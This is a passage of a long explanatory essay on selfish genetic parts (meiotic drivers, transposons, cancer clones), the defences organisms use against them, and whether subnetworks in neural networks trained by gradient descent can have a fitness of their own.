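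The equation describes change correctly but doesn't always identify its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* reports that neither Price's method nor its main alternative, contextual analysis, separates the causes properly in every case. If a defect halves a cell's rate of division whatever its neighbours do, groups with many defective cells grow more slowly. The first term of the equation is then not zero, even though belonging to a group made no difference to any cell.

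### How far a body suppresses selection among its parts

In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith treated the conditions for natural selection as a matter of degree. He calls a population that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population. A minimal Darwinian population has at least some variation, heredity and difference in reproduction, while a paradigm one meets these conditions well enough to produce complex new adaptations.

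*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of the book of that name with replies from its author, explains the main dimensions on which the book's author places populations. Three are how accurate inheritance is, how much variation is supplied, and how much one individual's success reduces another's. A fourth is whether similar individuals have similar fitness, since gradual improvement is difficult if almost every small change is disastrous. The last is whether success depends on an individual's own features or on circumstances such as its location.

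The most important distinction among a body's cells is whether they lie inside or outside the germline. Godfrey-Smith calls the process that produced this arrangement "de-Darwinization". As multicellular organisms evolved, their cells came to depend on one another, and most lost any chance of founding a new organism. Selection became less effective among cells and more effective among whole organisms.

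De-Darwinization is also a matter of degree. Many animals don't always start from a single cell or set aside a germline early in life, and *Multicellularity in animals* concludes that the potential for selection within organisms is the norm.

*Cancer and intercellular cooperation* suggests that cancer cells might be called "re-Darwinized". Germain (2012), in *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations*, accepts that selection occurs in tumours but argues that tumours are far from paradigm cases of it. Tumour cells vary much more than healthy ones, and they inherit their differences accurately enough for selection to work. The least stable tumours are usually the most aggressive, whereas they should be the weakest if too many mutations were ruining them. However, he argues that tumour cells' best-known abilities are mostly not the result of many small improvements, and that the existing machinery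 of healthy cells explains them better.

This fits the evidence that tumours reuse abilities their cells already had. But a part can do serious harm without evolving anything complex, so even a minimal Darwinian population can be dangerous. Germain also leaves out transmissible cancers, which have had far longer to evolve.

Genes are a difficult case for Godfrey-Smith's scheme. As Sterelny summarises the argument, the genes of a bacterium succeed or fail together, so they don't compete much inside it. In animals and plants, sex separates genes, but crossing-over also breaks up the stretches of DNA that might count as individuals. Godfrey-Smith accepts drivers and similar elements as real cases of selection among genes, though exceptional and perhaps marginal ones. The inversions that hold a driver's genes together make it a better candidate, because offspring inherit the whole block.

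### Three sources of conflict within a genome

Genes can conflict for reasons other than selection within organisms. In *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, Gardner and Ubeda (2017) count two genes as being in conflict if selection on one favours a change in the organism and selection on the other opposes it. They count a gene's success through both its carrier and its carrier's relatives, weighting each relative by its genetic relatedness to that gene. Their classification has three categories, which they illustrate with the genes on a male's X chromosome and those on his ordinary chromosomes.

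**Origin conflict** depends on which parent a gene came from. A male always receives his X from his mother, but an ordinary gene came from her only half the time. His X-linked genes therefore have a relatedness of one half to a half-sibling on his mother's side, and his ordinary genes one quarter. Suppose that if he helps the sibling, he has $C$ fewer offspring and the sibling has $B$ more. Selection on his X-linked genes favours helping if $C/B$ is below one half, and selection on his ordinary genes only if it is below one quarter, so they conflict when $C/B$ is between one quarter and one half.

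**Destination conflict** depends on which offspring receive the gene. A male's X goes to all of his daughters and none of his sons, while an ordinary gene goes to half of his daughters and half of his sons. Selection on X-linked genes therefore favours fathers sacrificing up to twice as much to care for daughters as selection on ordinary genes does.

**Situation conflict** depends on where a gene is usually found. An ornament that attracts both mates and predators might benefit males but harm females. X-linked genes would then benefit from it less often than autosomal genes, because X chromosomes are twice as common in females as in males.

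Transposons and meiotic drivers are both cases of destination conflict, because they reach more offspring, or leave more copies in them, than rival stretches of DNA do. Cancer fits less easily, because the main competitors in a tumour are cells with slightly different genomes.

Gardner and Ubeda object to defining genetic conflict as selection that favors a gene within individuals but opposes it between them. That definition leaves out conflicts between genes that are inherited fairly, such as those a mouse received from its mother and those from its father. The objection is sound, but it concerns more than defection. These conflicts also don't always harm the organism. If the opposing effects average out, the result can be best for it, and harm arises when one side prevails. Price's division into two levels therefore remains useful for identifying parts that gain a larger share by doing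 damage.

### When selection on wholes is too weak or too slow

Lewontin stressed that the strength of selection at any level depends on how quickly units at that level reproduce and die. If human cells divide once a week and a human generation lasts 30 years, about 1,500 cell generations fit into one human generation. Selection among a tumour's cells has therefore finished before selection among people can respond to the tumour.

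Selection between groups can outweigh selection within them if whole groups die out often enough. The myxoma virus, which Australia introduced to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. Each rabbit held a separate group of viruses, and milder strains had no advantage over deadly ones inside it. But mosquitoes spread the virus, and they don't bite dead rabbits, so a strain that killed quickly had less time to reach a new host. The virus became milder over the following years.

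*Fruit of Preterition*, which calls its approach "coalitional Darwinism", roughly estimates when selection on wholes is too weak. In a population of size $N$, chance alone changes a variant's share $p$ between generations with a variance of about $p(1-p)/N$. Selection can reliably favour a variant with an advantage $s$, or remove one with a disadvantage $s$, only if $sN$ is at least about one.

Suppose that a selfish part gains an advantage $s$ over rival parts and reduces the fitness of the whole by $rs$, so that $r$ is the harm done per unit of gain. The part can then evolve and persist if

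$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{part}}} \le s \le \frac{1}{r N_{\text{whole}}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{part}}$ and $N_{\text{whole}}$ are the effective population sizes of the parts and the wholes. Effective size measures how strongly chance affects a population and is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals. Below the lower limit, the gain is too small for selection among parts to favour it reliably. Above the upper limit, selection among wholes can remove it.

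With a million parts, 10,000 wholes and $r = 1$, the advantage has to be between 0.0001% and 0.01%. If the part does ten times as much harm for the same gain ($r = 10$), the upper limit falls to 0.001%. At $r = 100$ the two limits meet, and above that the range disappears. In general, the range exists only if $N_{\text{part}}$ is at least $r$ times $N_{\text{whole}}$.

The post calls this a toy model, and for simplicity the model assumes that parts and wholes have equally long generations. It works best when the harm is mild. An extra transposon copy that lowers its host's fitness by 0.01% is near the limit of what selection can remove from a population of 10,000. This agrees with the earlier finding that such copies can accumulate in small populations.

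But the estimate fails for strong drivers. The earlier driver reached 90% of offspring and reduced its carriers' fertility by 30%. Its transmission advantage is 80%, so $r$ is 0.375, and with 10,000 animals the upper limit on $s$ is about 0.03%. The driver's advantage is about 3,000 times that limit, so by this estimate selection should remove it, yet it spreads. The inequality compares each level of selection with chance, but not the two levels with each other. It therefore applies to parts whose harm is so small that selection barely acts on it, and misses those that spread despite obvious harm because their transmission advantage is larger.

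### Parasites among self-copying programs

If these conditions are enough to produce exploitation, it should also appear in populations without DNA. The ecologist Thomas Ray created such a population in Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991). He wrote one program of 80 instructions and placed it in a memory with room for 60,000. The system gave each program a little processing time in turn, occasionally changed instructions at random, and deleted programs when the memory became too full, usually the oldest or those that made the most errors.

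Ray designed the first program to do nothing except copy itself, but parasites typically appeared within a few million executed instructions. A full memory held about 375 programs, and each needed just over 800 instructions to make a copy, so a few million instructions amounted to only about ten generations.

A single mutation could create a parasite. Programs found their own sections by searching for marker patterns, and one mutation turned the marker at the start of the copying section into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring of that length, which had no copying section. Programs could execute but not overwrite each other's instructions, so these offspring used the copying section of a nearby 80-instruction program. They didn't harm the host directly, but they competed better for space and processing time.

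Some hosts then became immune to the parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around the immunity. Other programs exploited the parasites by diverting them into copying the exploiters' code, which drove the parasites extinct. The remaining programs were close relatives. Some evolved to reproduce only in groups, in which neighbours helped each other to run, but cheaters then invaded those groups.

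Tierra is good evidence that self-copying programs can evolve exploitation that nobody designed. It is weaker evidence about parts working against a whole, because the 45-instruction parasite was never part of its host. The cheaters in cooperative groups are a closer match. Self-copying alone wasn't enough for exploitation to evolve. Computer viruses in 1991 could copy themselves but, as Ray noted, didn't evolve. He expected almost any mutation in ordinary machine code to break a program, so he designed an instruction set that tolerated mutations better. He also let programs use their neighbours' code.

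### Which conditions are necessary

Variation, heredity and a local advantage seem necessary in every case. The *Notch1* mutants, for example, lose their advantage once they have no normal neighbours. Cells that divide faster only because they are near a wound don't pass on the faster rate.

A part must also be able to change its share independently of the whole's success. Fair inheritance normally prevents a gene from doing this. A part can do it much more easily if it copies itself separately, but meiotic drive shows that separate copying isn't necessary.

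Some outcomes require weak selection on wholes, but others don't. A harmful element in the germline can persist over many generations only if its gain offsets its cost, if the cost is too small for selection to remove it, or if new copies keep arriving. A tumour requires none of these conditions, because it can arise afresh in each body however strongly selection favours people who don't get cancer.

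Large numbers and many generations help, since they provide more mutations and more time for small advantages to accumulate. Parts with larger advantages need less time. A strong driver can become common in a few dozen host generations, while a small shift in cell division may take decades to produce a large clone. Sex is necessary for a germline element that harms its host to spread as Hickey described, but tumour cells multiply without it. Complex adaptations aren't necessary, because a single mutation created a parasite in Tierra and one can be enough to start a growing clone in the oesophagus.

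## What keeps selfish parts in check?

Organisms restrain selfish parts by removing the conditions those parts need to spread. No single mechanism works against transposons, drivers and mutant cells alike, and none is completely effective.

| Mechanism | Condition it removes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fair meiosis and recombination | A lasting advantage over partner genes | Drivers whose parts stay together |
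| Suppressor genes | The advantage of a particular driver | Drivers that do little harm, and a few old ones that do a lot |
| Small-RNA silencing | Extra copies within the genome | New transposons, until the cell has matching RNAs |
| Growth from a single cell | Inherited variation among a body's cells | Anything already in that cell, and later mutations |
| Early separation of the germline | The route to offspring | Mutations in the germline itself |
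| Cell death, tumour suppressors and immune surveillance | Local gains by mutant cells | Clones that disable these defences |

### Why meiosis is usually fair

Fair inheritance depends partly on the machinery of meiosis. *B chromosomes reveal a female meiotic drive suppression system in Drosophila melanogaster* (Hanlon and Hawley, 2023) examines extra chromosomes that fruit flies can do without and that normally have no advantage in being inherited. In females with both a particular rearranged chromosome and a disabling mutation in *matrimony*, a gene that regulates meiosis, the extra chromosomes reached more than their fair share of offspring. The normal version of the gene evidently helps prevent this.

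Recombination, the reshuffling of genes during meiosis, is another safeguard. Many gamete killers, like *Segregation Distorter*, need both a killer gene and a resistant version of its target. Suppose the killer destroys every gamete with an ordinary target, and recombination separates the two parts in a fraction $r$ of gametes. All the survivors then have the resistant target, but only a fraction $1-r$ of them also have the killer. If the driver lowers its carrier's number of offspring by a fraction $s$, the rule for the spread of a rare driver becomes

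$$2(1-r)(1-s) > 1.$$

When the two parts sit on different chromosomes, $r$ is one half. The killer reaches half of the offspring, as an ordinary gene does, so it cannot spread if it lowers fitness at all. The resistant target does better because all the survivors carry it, and as it spreads, it leaves the killer with nothing to kill. This safeguard fails when $r$ is close to zero, as it is inside an inversion. It also fails against single-gene drivers such as *wtf*.

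### The parliament of genes

Recombination also determines which genes benefit from a driver. Genes close to the driver are usually inherited with it, whereas genes on other chromosomes gain nothing from drive and lose if the organism has fewer or weaker offspring. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that any of these other genes can therefore spread by suppressing the driver. Since there are thousands of them, a suppressor is likely to arise. In a later passage, which Veller (2022) quotes in *Mendel's First Law*, Leigh described a "parliament of genes", "the overwhelming majority of which will combine against any member" that gains at the common expense. The genes don't need to coordinate, because selection acts on each suppressor separately.

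Scott and West (2019) turned this argument into mathematical models in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. They considered genes that gain transmission by distorting some trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. A distorter with greater strength $d$ gains more transmission but also does more harm. A suppressor elsewhere in the genome switches the distorter off, but does some harm of its own, which doesn't depend on $d$. The suppressor spreads when it harms the organism less than the distortion does.

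The first of the three main results was that a distorter either does little harm or meets a suppressor. In one simulation, distortion lowers fitness by $d/2$ and complete suppression lowers it by 10%. A distorter with $d = 0.1$ lowers fitness by only 5%, less than suppression would, so a suppressor doesn't spread. At $d = 0.3$ the loss is 15%, and a suppressor does spread. The distorter then disappears, because suppression still lowers its carriers' fitness but the distorter no longer gains any transmission. Strong distorters generally disappear faster than weak ones.

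Weak distorters also tend to become stronger. A mutant version with a slightly larger $d$ replaces the original if its extra transmission outweighs the extra harm, which in this example is true up to $d = 1$. Selection among distorters therefore makes them strong enough that selection favors suppressing them.

The third result concerns the number of genes on each side. Let $f$ be the fraction of the genome that would gain from a given distortion. If new distorters arise at a rate $\rho_D$ per gene and suppressors at a rate $\rho_S$, the average distortion over long periods is about

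$$d \cdot \frac{f}{1-f} \cdot \frac{\rho_D}{\rho_S}.$$

Scott and West estimate that about 4% of the genes in a woman's cells would gain from a bias towards daughters. With equal rates, the average distortion would be about 4% of the full strength. Genome size and the overall mutation rate don't affect this average when $f$ is small, because increasing either one makes distorters and suppressors appear faster by the same factor.

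Observations of sex-ratio drivers mostly agree with the models. Biologists have found suppressors in most species with a driving X chromosome, and populations of *D. simulans* with stronger distortion also have stronger suppression. One suppressor in that species, *nmy*, makes small RNAs that destroy the driver's RNA, and it probably does the fly very little harm.

The models leave out transposons and drivers such as *Segregation Distorter*, which gain an advantage without changing a trait. Scott and West justify this by arguing that the harm these elements do also hurts the elements themselves, so selection on the whole genome should reduce it. That is true of side effects, but *Segregation Distorter* gains its advantage by killing sperm, so it can't simply avoid the loss of fertility this causes.

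Veller's model covers drivers whose main cost falls on individuals with two copies. A suppressor on another chromosome then does nothing for the animal that carries it. It gains only because that animal's offspring inherit the driver less often. Suppose the driver has frequency $p$, reaches a fraction $(1+\delta)/2$ of its carriers' gametes, and lowers the fitness of individuals with two copies by $s$. The suppressor's advantage is then about

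$$2p^2(1-p)\,\delta s.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $s = 0.1$, the driver settles at $p = 0.5$, and an unlinked suppressor has an advantage of about 0.125%. A suppressor right next to the driver's site, on a chromosome without the driver, has an advantage of about 2.5%. If suppression reduces fitness by 1%, only the closely linked suppressor can spread, even though the rest of the genome contains far more genes. Those unlinked genes matter more when drive is strong. Making both $\delta$ and $s$ ten times larger raises the unlinked suppressor's advantage roughly a hundredfold, although the formula is less accurate for strong selection.

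Suppressors of *Segregation Distorter*, a strong driver, are common. Chang and colleagues tested 88 fly strains from North Carolina whose chromosomes had a sensitive target, and 74 of them carried something that reduced the driver's transmission from 100% to below 90%. Some of these suppressors may not have evolved against the driver, because they are also common in Texas, where the driver is absent.

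### Drivers that have lasted without suppression

A few drivers have lasted far longer than we would expect from the parliament of genes. The sex-ratio driver of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* sits in inversions that are more than a million years old, and nobody has found a suppressor of it. The *t* haplotype of mice is similarly old and also seems to lack suppressors. The fly driver is harder to reconcile with Scott and West's models, because those models cover drivers that distort the sex ratio, as it does.

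Price and colleagues consider several explanations for the apparent lack of suppressors. Researchers are unlikely to have missed them, because they have searched in four separate decades in the places where the driver is common. The driver does substantial harm, since females with two copies have fewer than half as many offspring as other females. The species can probably evolve suppressors, because its Colombian subspecies has completely suppressed a different driver. Bad luck is also unlikely, given the size of the populations and the time available.

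They suspect that the driver has become too complex to suppress easily. Its inversions cause more than 2,100 genes to be inherited together, and past suppressors may have favoured changes in some of these genes that restored drive. Suppressors that no longer worked but still reduced fitness would have disappeared. A new suppressor would then have to overcome all of these changes at once. They acknowledge that this explanation has a weakness, because the added complexity should decay once there are no suppressors left to overcome.

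Crosses between the subspecies give some evidence of an older conflict. Edvalson and Larracuente describe experiments in which researchers bred the American driver into flies whose other chromosomes all came from the Colombian subspecies. Most of the males were sterile, but an ordinary American X chromosome did not have this effect. The driver may kill all the sperm in these males, including those that carry it, because the Colombian flies lack a suppressor that American flies evolved long ago. The genes responsible are still unknown.

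Multiple mating by females limits the spread of both drivers. This may weaken selection for suppressor genes, since a suppressor is useful only in families that carry the driver. But the fly driver is still common near the Mexican border, so rarity can't fully explain the lack of suppressors. Scott and West claim only that drivers are usually suppressed, which is compatible with these cases. But the cases do show that even under strong selection, a suppressor may not evolve in a million years.

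### How cells recognise a transposon

A suppressor gene usually acts on a single driver. Against transposons, animals have a more general system based on piRNAs, RNA molecules just 24–31 letters long, and the PIWI proteins that carry them. *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism* (2024) reports that it operates in all animals. In the usual account, silencing begins as follows:

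1. A transposon enters a species and copies itself freely, because the germline cells have no piRNAs that match it.
2. One copy happens to land in a piRNA cluster, a stretch of the genome that contains many remnants of old transposons.
3. The cell transcribes the cluster into long RNA molecules and cuts them into piRNAs, some of which now match the new transposon.
4. PIWI proteins use these piRNAs as guides. When a piRNA pairs with the transposon's RNA, the protein cuts that RNA, and the fragments help to produce more piRNAs. In the nucleus, the same kind of guide leads to tighter packing of the transposon's DNA, so the cell transcribes it less.
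5. Offspring inherit the insertion in the cluster and can make the same piRNAs.

The cluster thus serves as a memory. It holds a piece of each transposon that has landed in it, and the cell uses that piece to recognise all the transposon's other copies in the genome. The small RNAs that protect the eggs of females with the *P* element are piRNAs of this kind.

If a transposon inserts at random, the chance that an insertion lands in a piRNA cluster equals the clusters' share of the genome. *The impact of insertion bias into piRNA clusters* (2025) uses 3% as an example. At that rate, a fly with 23 independent insertions has about an even chance of having at least one in a cluster ($1 - 0.97^{23} \approx 0.5$). A transposon therefore becomes more likely to be silenced as it spreads.

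But a useful insertion first appears in a single animal, and the rest of the population remains unprotected. *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations may fail to establish an effective piRNA-based host defense* (2024) followed the *P* element in laboratory populations of 250 flies. Flies in two populations developed the cycle of cutting and piRNA production, but in another population the cycle failed to start.

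An element may not need to land in a cluster to be silenced. *Retrovirus insertions in host transcripts trigger de novo piRNA immunity* (2026) examined *Tirant*, an element that recently invaded *D. melanogaster*. In the cells that surround the developing eggs, a reversed piece of the element inside the RNA of an ordinary gene was enough to trigger silencing. The researchers confirmed this by adding an artificial gene with such a piece outside any cluster. Many more insertions could therefore trigger silencing than the usual account suggests.

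Control of transposons has to come mainly from the host, because transposons seldom evolve restraint, even though those that do less harm have healthier hosts. In the 2025 simulations, transposons generally didn't benefit from a tendency to land in piRNA clusters, which would limit further copying. In earlier models, lower jump rates evolved only in special circumstances, such as when recombination was rare. Frequent recombination soon separates a restrained copy from the genome it has spared from harm, while less restrained copies keep multiplying.

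### Starting from one cell and setting the germline apart

Most animals start as a single fertilised egg, which limits the threat from mutant cells. If a body grew from a mixed group of cells instead, some of them might already be better than others at multiplying in ways that harm the body.

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the available cells are selfish and that each body starts from $n$ of them, chosen at random. The variance in the selfish share divides into a part between bodies and a part within them:

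$$\underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{between bodies}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}_{\text{within bodies}}.$$

When each body grows from a single founding cell, all the genetic variance lies between bodies, so the within-group part of Price's equation starts at zero in every generation. With ten founding cells, only a tenth of the variance lies between bodies, and selection within bodies can act on the rest.

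Slime moulds of the genus *Dictyostelium* lack this protection. Their cells feed separately and gather into a body when food runs out. Some die to form a stalk, while others become spores. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos explain in *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution* that such organisms are prone to internal conflict because unrelated cells can join the same body.

Starting a body from one cell doesn't remove a transposon or driver already in that cell, or prevent new mutations as the body grows. Separating the germline early keeps most of these later mutations from reaching offspring. The separation is less strict in plants, where the growing tips of a shoot produce both its stem and its flowers, so a mutation that spreads there can end up in seeds. Even strict separation doesn't stop selection among germline cells, which is how selfish mutations spread in the human testis.

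The separation of germline and body cells may not have evolved to suppress conflict. In relatives of the green alga *Volvox*, a colony can sink if all its cells stop swimming to divide, so it helps if some keep swimming while others reproduce. Body cells may also spare the germline by doing work that damages DNA. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos see these explanations as complementary. Whatever the separation's origin, few mutations in body cells reach offspring.

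### Peto's paradox

A body has to stop individual clones of mutant cells to survive the mutations that arise during its life. Damaged cells can stop dividing or kill themselves, often through the protein made by *TP53*. A mutant cell usually has to lose both copies of a tumour-suppressor gene to escape that gene's control. Immune cells also destroy some abnormal cells. People who take immune-suppressing drugs after an organ transplant develop cancer about twice as often as other people, although viruses cause part of the excess.

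Larger and longer-lived animals should need stronger defences. If a cancer requires $M$ mutations in one cell, an animal's lifetime risk is approximately

$$R \approx C(\mu b T)^M$$

when the risk is small. Here $C$ is the number of cells that could start the cancer, $\mu$ is the mutation rate per division, $b$ is the number of divisions per year and $T$ is the lifespan in years. Doubling the number of cells doubles the risk, but doubling the lifespan multiplies it by $2^M$, or 64 if $M$ is six.

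The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long. With $M = 6$, the formula predicts a risk $1{,}000 \times 30^6$ times as high, or roughly 700 billion times. Since a risk can't exceed 100%, this means that no human could survive with a mouse's defences. The actual difference in cancer rates is far smaller, a discrepancy biologists call Peto's paradox.

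In *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, Nunney (2022) calculated how much extra protection an elephant would need compared with the rock hyrax, a three-kilogram relative. The elephant weighs about 1,340 times as much and keeps reproducing for about six times as long. Without extra protection, its risk of a colorectal cancer that requires four mutations ($M = 4$) would be about 1.6 million times as high. Raising $M$ by only 3.6 would cancel this out, because with these figures each additional required mutation multiplies the risk by about 0.02. That increase corresponds to roughly two extra tumour-suppressor genes with two copies each. Lowering the mutation rate alone would require a 36-fold reduction.

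Several recent studies have tested whether Peto's paradox exists. In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed post-mortem records from 263 species and found that larger species have more malignant tumours. But birds and mammals whose body size had evolved quickly had fewer than expected for their size. They estimated that an Asian elephant has the cancer risk expected of an animal a tenth of its size.

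Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, and Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, both argued that Peto's point was that size affects cancer risk far less than the arithmetic predicts, not that it has no effect. Compton, Vincze and colleagues also objected that Butler's measure of rapid evolution counts lineages that shrank as well as those that grew. The disagreement is largely about what counts as the paradox, and Butler's own results imply that large animals have better defences against cancer.

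The exact relationship between body size and cancer is still poorly known. In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed several sets of zoo records and found that larger mammals had more malignant tumours but fewer deaths from cancer, though both trends are very uncertain. For many species, such records include only a few dozen post-mortems. *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) shows that the answer has also depended on the statistical method. For Asian elephants alone, Compton and colleagues cite estimates of malignancy from 0.4% to 14.6%.

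### What elephants and whales do differently

Elephants became the standard example of cancer suppression after researchers found about 20 copies of *TP53* in their genome, compared with one in humans. Elephant cells also kill themselves more readily than human cells when their DNA is damaged. The extra copies seemed the obvious cause, particularly since mice with additional copies of *TP53* resist cancer, according to *The Role of TP53 in Adaptation and Evolution* (2023).

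Nunney's analysis of the sequences makes this explanation doubtful. The 19 extra copies in African elephants all descend from one that had shrunk from 390 amino acids to 157 before it multiplied, and 14 of them now encode 88 or fewer. He found no convincing sign that selection had favoured them, and their number fits a model in which they accumulated by chance. He also calculated that elephants would need only one or two additional tumour suppressors, far fewer than 19.

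One or two of the copies might still be useful. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* (2023) reports that one of the shortened copies can trigger cell death. Elephants probably have other defences too. *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* (2024) lists faster DNA repair among them and identifies 496 genes with signs of positive selection in the elephant lineage. The claim that elephant cells respond unusually strongly to damage seems safer than the claim that extra *TP53* copies protect elephants from cancer.

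Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years and have no extra copies of *TP53*. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) discusses experiments on their connective-tissue cells. The researchers expected these cells to need more cancer-causing mutations than human cells to turn cancerous, but they needed fewer. The whale cells were better at repairing broken DNA, partly because they make large amounts of a protein called CIRBP. Human cells repaired breaks more efficiently when the researchers made them produce the whale version of the protein.

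In the formula, bowheads seem to have a low mutation rate $\mu$ rather than a high $M$. The whale tumours the researchers sequenced also had fewer mutations than human or mouse tumours. Experiments on cultured cells can't show how much a low mutation rate reduces cancer risk in a living whale, but they suggest that a large animal can lower its risk without killing more cells.

### Why the defences weaken with age

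Selection favours protection against cancer only to the extent that cancer reduces the number of surviving offspring. Suppose a gene variant gives its carriers a 1% chance of dying of cancer at a particular age. If they would have had all their children after that age, the variant reduces their number of offspring by 1% on average. If they would have had only a tenth of their children after it, the reduction is 0.1%. If they have finished having and raising children by then, the reduction is close to zero, and selection can hardly remove the variant.

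Most cancers occur in this late period. If a cancer requires six mutations, its cumulative risk rises with the sixth power of age, so the risk by age 40 is only about one sixty-fourth of the risk by age 80. A defence that works well for 40 years can therefore fail often over 80, and selection does little to improve it.

Nunney tested this idea with worldwide data on ten human cancers. Tissues whose stem cells divide often should have more cancer than others, but selection should have given them stronger protection during the reproductive years, so their excess of cancer should appear mainly after those years. The data matched this prediction. Dujon and colleagues add that anticancer defences use energy and compete with other functions, so selection should not eliminate cancer entirely, even in younger animals.

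### Arms races and reused genes

Suppression can create new problems. When a suppressor spreads, selection favours drivers that still work in its presence, and then new suppressors of those drivers. Separate populations go through different rounds of this arms race, so their drivers and suppressors may no longer match when the populations meet.

A genetic conflict that has ended within one population can still help to separate that population from another, as in the two subspecies of *D. pseudoobscura*. When a Colombian female mates with an American male, their sons are almost completely sterile. As these sons age, they produce a few offspring, most of them daughters. Both effects trace to a single region of the Colombian X chromosome, *Overdrive*. Colombian flies suppress *Overdrive*, so it has no visible effect on their own sex ratio.

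Hosts have also put selfish DNA to use. In a small example, the fly uses the *Tirant* insertions that trigger silencing to control the rest of the element. A much older example is in the immune system of humans and other jawed vertebrates. To make antibodies against many different microbes, developing immune cells cut out segments of their antibody genes and join the remaining ones in different combinations. Two proteins, RAG1 and RAG2, do the cutting, and their genes almost certainly come from a transposon that used them to cut itself out of DNA. Lancelets, small fish-like relatives of vertebrates, still have a transposon with both genes.

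The reused RAG enzymes sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place. A cell may then join part of an antibody gene to a gene that controls growth or survival, which is how some human lymphomas begin.

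## Does a subnetwork have a fitness of its own under gradient descent?

Organisms' defences against selfish parts all work by removing some advantage in transmission, so they apply only to parts that have one. A meiotic driver can reach a larger fraction of its carrier's offspring even as the number of offspring falls. Plain gradient descent, however, changes every weight according to the loss of the whole network, so a subnetwork seems to have no fitness of its own. This argument is exact only for very small steps and a single loss, and real training often uses larger steps and more than one loss.

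### What each weight contributes to a step

Write $g_i = \partial L/\partial\theta_i$ for the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$. Gradient descent changes that weight by

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, g_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size (the $\alpha$ of the earlier formula). If the step is small, the change in the loss is roughly each weight's slope multiplied by its movement, added up over all the weights:

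$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\Delta\theta_i = -\eta \sum_i g_i^2.$$

A square can't be negative, so each weight contributes a term that is zero or negative, and so does any block of weights, including any subnetwork. To first order, ignoring the curvature of the loss, no subnetwork's change makes the network worse. Growth by itself also brings a subnetwork no advantage in the update, because its size matters only if it affects the slopes.

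A network has two weights, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1.5$, and outputs their sum, 2. The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, so the loss starts at 0.5. Both weights affect the output equally, so the slope of the loss with respect to each is 1. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, one step lowers both weights by 0.1, although $b$ is three times as large as $a$. The loss falls by 0.18 to 0.32, while the first-order formula predicts a fall of 0.2.

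In the earlier formula for a variant's share, each copy leaves further copies, so a variant's numbers change in proportion to how many copies already exist. If $a$ and $b$ were the numbers of copies of two equally fit variants, both would shrink by the same percentage and $b$ would keep its 75% of the total. Gradient descent instead subtracts the same amount from each, so $b$'s share of the output rises to 78%. With further training, $a$ approaches zero and $b$ approaches 1.

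It looks as though $b$ has driven $a$ extinct. But if the target had been 3, both weights would have risen by 0.5, and $b$'s share would have fallen to 67%. The shares depend on the starting values and the target, and $b$ has no advantage over $a$ in either case. (In networks with several layers, weights multiply each other, so a strong pathway can speed its own growth.)

Backpropagation calculates the slopes by applying the chain rule backwards through the network, starting from the loss. Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018), in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, contrast this with evolution, where a self-replicating part may raise its own fitness at the expense of the larger structure. Backpropagation instead gives each weight a number that summarises how it should change to suit the rest of the network. They conclude that backpropagation plays the role of group selection,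 because it makes the weights act together.

This argument is mathematical rather than experimental, but the first-order formula supports it. The comparison with group selection may even understate the difference, because selection between groups has to outweigh selection within them, and plain gradient descent has no selection within the network.

### Which conditions does a subnetwork meet?

A network starts with variation because engineers give its weights random initial values. Ding and colleagues found faint versions of many different circles in their untrained networks. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) accepts that gradient descent acts as a selective force, strengthening some patterns and weakening others, but says that training has no built-in way to generate new variation on what it has selected.

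Schaub takes the opposite view in *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019). He proposes that training is a form of genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs by scoring them, keeping the better ones and combining pairs at random. On his account, a gradient step scores and selects features of the network, and weights that are still random then combine the strengthened features into new candidates. He counts more than eight million candidate features in each layer of BERT, a language model from 2018.

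Schaub offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. He may be right that training keeps producing new combinations, but that wouldn't give a feature a fitness separate from the network's. On his account, a feature grows because it correlates with the correct answer, which is the same as saying that strengthening it lowers the loss.

Heredity is harder to find. Lewontin's condition requires offspring to resemble their parents, but weights have no offspring. A subnetwork closely resembles its earlier self after a gradient step because the same weights persist with small changes.

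Some biologists think persistence can be enough for adaptation. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, replaces Lewontin's conditions with three that don't mention reproduction: features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and a state lasts about as long as the states just before it did. He illustrates this with a lock with 23 letter wheels. At one random guess per second, finding a particular phrase would take about $10^{25}$ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, a single lock reaches the phrase in about ten minutes without copying itself.

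Arthur includes neural networks among his examples, and the description fits them reasonably well. Under it, a subnetwork can succeed by lasting. But a wheel that stays in place doesn't take over other wheels, and it stays because its letter is part of the phrase the whole lock is supposed to show.

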